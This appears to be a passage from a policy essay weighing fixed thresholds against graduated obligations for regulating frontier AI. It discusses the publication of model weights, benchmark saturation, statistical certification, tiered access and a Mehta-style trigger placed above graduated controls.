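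The pyramid is a weaker precedent for a graduated AI rule than it looks, because it escalates with a firm's conduct, not with the danger. A developer might cooperate fully and still have a model dangerous enough to belong in the top tier from the first day. Removing the severest sanction from the pyramid would also weaken the milder ones. Braithwaite argues in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that regulators can rely on persuasion when they have both severe sanctions and a range of milder ones.

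Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, showed that the best penalty and the best amount of care in court can jump as harm increases, even if both work smoothly. This could happen because careful trials make heavy penalties safer to use, which in turn makes careful trials more worthwhile. An authority may do best with cheap checks and light penalties up to some level of harm, then switch to expensive checks and heavy penalties. For AI, that would mean automated tests and routine safeguards for most models and, for a few, a full investigation with the power to stop a release.

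### The case for a line

A graduated rule relies on someone being able to correct a mistake. A bank that holds slightly too little capital can keep more of its profit next quarter, and if the whole system is short, the central bank can lend. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no such backstop. If a dangerous model spreads, no institution can step in to undo the damage, so limiting the harm depends almost entirely on what is done before the model spreads.

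The clearest case for a line is a developer publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anterola and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can copy them, retrain the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automatic tools. The developer cannot monitor these copies or call them back. The main decision is therefore whether to allow publication at all. Even a rule that required a little more testing for each extra point on a test of dangerous capabilities would have to prohibit publication at some score.

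This argument is strong, but it applies only to acts that nobody can undo. It does not show that a company should face an all-or-nothing decision about how many hours of testing to commission or how many customers to serve. Test results are also noisy, so a model that scores just under a line may really be over it. A line meant to prevent irreversible harm therefore has to sit well below the level at which the harm becomes likely.

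Advocates of a line can also argue that the tests are too coarse to support finer gradations. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a test score as the sum of the model's true ability, a systematic bias and random noise that grows as the test ages. A question distinguishes models best when its difficulty is close to their ability, and it stops separating the leading models once they can all answer it. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, has reached that point, with the best models solving about 93 percent of it, according to Anterola and colleagues.

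To grade models along a whole scale, examiners need good questions at every level and must keep writing harder ones as models improve. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise at an increasing rate, because few people can write questions that the best systems can't answer. A test for a single line needs only questions around one level of difficulty. It can still show that a model is past the line long after it can no longer measure by how much.

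That reasoning is a stronger argument against a fine scale than against three or four steps. A test for a single threshold also becomes less reliable over time, because its questions leak into training data and a model may then pass or fail based on memory. Any rule that depends on test scores will need a budget for new tests.

The remaining argument for a line is that outsiders can check it. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, which was followed by widespread "null compliance." In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) favor thresholds based on computing power partly because a company can estimate the figure before training and its computing supplier can verify it. They recommend such thresholds only as a first filter for choosing which models to study more closely, because computing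 power is a crude guide to danger. Techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would, so the danger of a model at a given threshold can change considerably.

Levy and Perl want a verifiable line for performance. A public authority would first decide what failure rate society will accept, as aviation authorities do when they require flight controls to fail no more than once in a billion hours. A statistical test would then establish an upper limit on the system's real failure rate, and anyone could repeat the test against the same standard to confirm or overturn the system's certificate. The method covers a system's own errors, such as a car failing to brake, but not deliberate misuse. Low failure rates also take many tests to verify. If a model fails none of ten tests, an examiner can be 95 percent confident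 only that its failure rate is below 26 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

Anterola and colleagues propose a scheme with several levels for cyberattacks, the lowest of which is a yes-or-no test. A model reaches that level if it completes the entire 32-step attack at least once, given a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts announced in advance. No model had done so before 2026, so a first success marks a real change. They also argue that a threshold of zero is harder to dispute than one of, say, 5 percent, which somebody would have to defend.

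To keep the rung from depending on one lucky attempt, the rule requires the lower end of the statistical range to be above zero. With the chosen method, however, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so the safeguard does nothing. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 79 percent chance in 30, so the result still depends on luck and on the number of attempts. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1 percent would fix this, since the model would need two successes in ten attempts instead of one. Someone would then have to defend the choice of 1 percent. A line that outsiders can check is worth having, but setting it at zero does not avoid the usual argument about where to put it.

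### Which consequences come in degrees

Much of the disagreement disappears if the rule treats consequences differently depending on whether a developer or regulator can adjust them later.

| Consequence | By degrees? | What limits the grading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Yes, by hours, independence and access | Repeating the same tests adds little |
| Security against theft | Yes, by level of protection | A stolen copy is as permanent as a published one |
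| Monitoring | Yes, by share of activity and speed of response | It works only while the developer runs the model |
| Breadth of access | Yes, by customer, function and number of users | What a user has already learned cannot be taken back |
| Publishing weights | No | Nobody can recall the copies |

Testing is the easiest obligation to raise by degrees, because a developer can commission another hundred hours of it or give an outside team deeper access without reorganizing its business. Monitoring is nearly as easy, although its cost rises with the amount of activity monitored.

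Security also comes in levels, but the first level has to be set before the model can be tested. Bommasani and colleagues note that different measures become available at different times, and that a rule cannot require a precaution before anyone knows that it applies. By the time a developer can test a model, a thief may already have copied it. The initial level of security therefore has to depend on something known before training, such as the planned computing power or a forecast from the previous model. The test result can raise the level afterwards, but it cannot protect the model during training.

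Obligations can be adjusted most finely by controlling who has access to a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that company frameworks and computing thresholds mostly determine what developers must do as capability rises, and do much less to determine who may use the resulting model. It proposes tiers of access that could reuse the tests developers already run. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Astra already worked roughly this way. Anterola and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering expected harm, which could make the same model unacceptable for public release but acceptable for a small, well-vetted group.

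Graduated access works better against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. If a hacker misuses a model, the developer can close the account and the victims can repair their systems, but closing an account achieves little once someone has obtained a workable plan for a pathogen. Access requirements for biological knowledge should therefore rise much more steeply from tier to tier, and the most dangerous functions may need a fixed line of their own.

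Publishing a model's weights cannot be spread out in the same way, because a developer either publishes them or does not. It can take gradual steps beforehand, such as giving researchers early access, publishing a smaller version, or waiting a few months to see how people misuse the model through an interface.

A rule should tolerate less doubt about a step that a developer cannot reverse than about one it can. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to its users, and further tests would show for certain whether it is dangerous but cause a delay costing $0.1 billion. If the developer publishes the weights before testing and the model is dangerous, it does $10 billion of harm, though users still get the $1 billion benefit. If the developer instead offers the model through an interface, it can withdraw a dangerous model when the tests come back, with $0.2 billion of harm in the meantime and no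 lasting benefit. On these figures, publishing before the tests finish makes sense only if the chance of danger is below 1.1 percent, while opening the interface makes sense at any chance below 50 percent.

Real tests are never conclusive, and the size of the gap between the two answers depends on invented amounts of harm, though the direction of the result is less sensitive to them. A rule for publication should demand much stronger evidence than a rule for access, and a model that passes one should not automatically pass the other. The line should also depend on what is already public, because publishing another set of weights adds less danger when equally capable ones are available. Otherwise the rule would restrain a careful developer without protecting anyone. The weakness of this allowance is that each new publication, however small a step beyond the last, becomes the reason to permit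 the next.

### A trigger above the slope

*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) considers what people might owe to AI systems that could be conscious. It uses thresholds to determine when an organization must act and gradations to determine how much weight to give the matter. Mehta's answer for AI risk has the same structure.

He would set the ordinary level of control from trailing measures, which look back over a recent period. The rule would also specify a trigger in advance, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous capability crossing a published threshold. Controls would then tighten at once, without waiting for the trailing measures. The look-back period would be weeks to a few quarters, much shorter than in banking, because AI abilities change quickly.

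Trailing measures discourage the kind of trimming that banks do in the last week of December, since a brief dip hardly moves an average, but they also respond slowly to real increases. Suppose the rule averages over six months and a developer gives a model so much more autonomy that its Compute-at-Risk goes from 2 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵ overnight. The average would take four and a half months to reach the tier edge at 5 × 10²⁵, and the trigger is meant for such cases.

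A trigger also brings back a sudden jump in obligations, and how much that matters depends on the controls just below it. If a model faces almost no obligations before the trigger and $100 million of them afterwards, its developer has a strong incentive to aim for a score slightly under it. If graduated controls already cost $80 million by that point, crossing adds only $20 million, so the developer gains a fifth as much by staying just under. A regulator who wants developers not to dodge the trigger should therefore make the controls below it rise steeply, and reserve the trigger for consequences that cannot be imposed by degrees.

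Mehta does not specify which controls the trigger would tighten. Good candidates are those a developer can easily reverse, such as cutting a model's access to outside networks, freezing the number of users and suspending the model's ability to change live software. A false alarm would cause a few weeks of inconvenience, so the regulator can set a sensitive trigger, and by Andreoni's reasoning it will be more willing to let the trigger operate. The same alarm should also suspend any plan to publish the weights, because a few weeks' delay would do far less harm than publishing them by mistake.

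A trigger that tightens controls immediately needs an equally definite rule for loosening them, or the developer may retest until the result improves. A model that completes the simulated attack 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts in a repeat test and looking harmless. If the rule counted every attempt since the alarm and required 30 without a success, its chance of passing would fall to 21 percent, and with 60 attempts to about 5 percent. Independent testers should make the attempts, and the developer should have to report them all.

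Developers are likely to object that the trigger penalizes the companies that test most honestly, since a company that elicits less from its model is less likely to set it off. Mehta's weighted hours partly answer this objection, because a model with little independent testing already faces heavier controls. But this works only if being under-tested is about as burdensome as setting off the trigger, and Mehta does not compare the two in his example.

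Mehta also wants requirements to rise and fall with the pace of the whole industry, as some bank buffers rise when lending grows too fast. He proposes a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how quickly total Compute-at-Risk is growing across the largest developers. A government coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could choose the level of the requirements. Rivals would face the same pressure at the same time, but a cautious developer would also face stricter requirements because of a surge that others caused. Mehta admits that no one could tell from the index alone whether companies were racing each other or happened to share a real advance.

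The coordinator's discretion may be the weakest part of the hybrid. The Federal Reserve kept its buffers frozen in 2026 even though its formula called for new ones, and an AI agency under pressure to help domestic companies could similarly ignore a trigger. Mehta also worries about the opposite abuse, that a government could use safety reports to watch or coerce companies. He would limit by law what the agency may do with the information, allow companies to appeal to the courts, and make the legislature renew the scheme periodically. A trigger published in advance would at least let outsiders see when the agency should have acted, provided the agency also published the test results or let an independent body confirm that a model had crossed the threshold without revealing how it did so.
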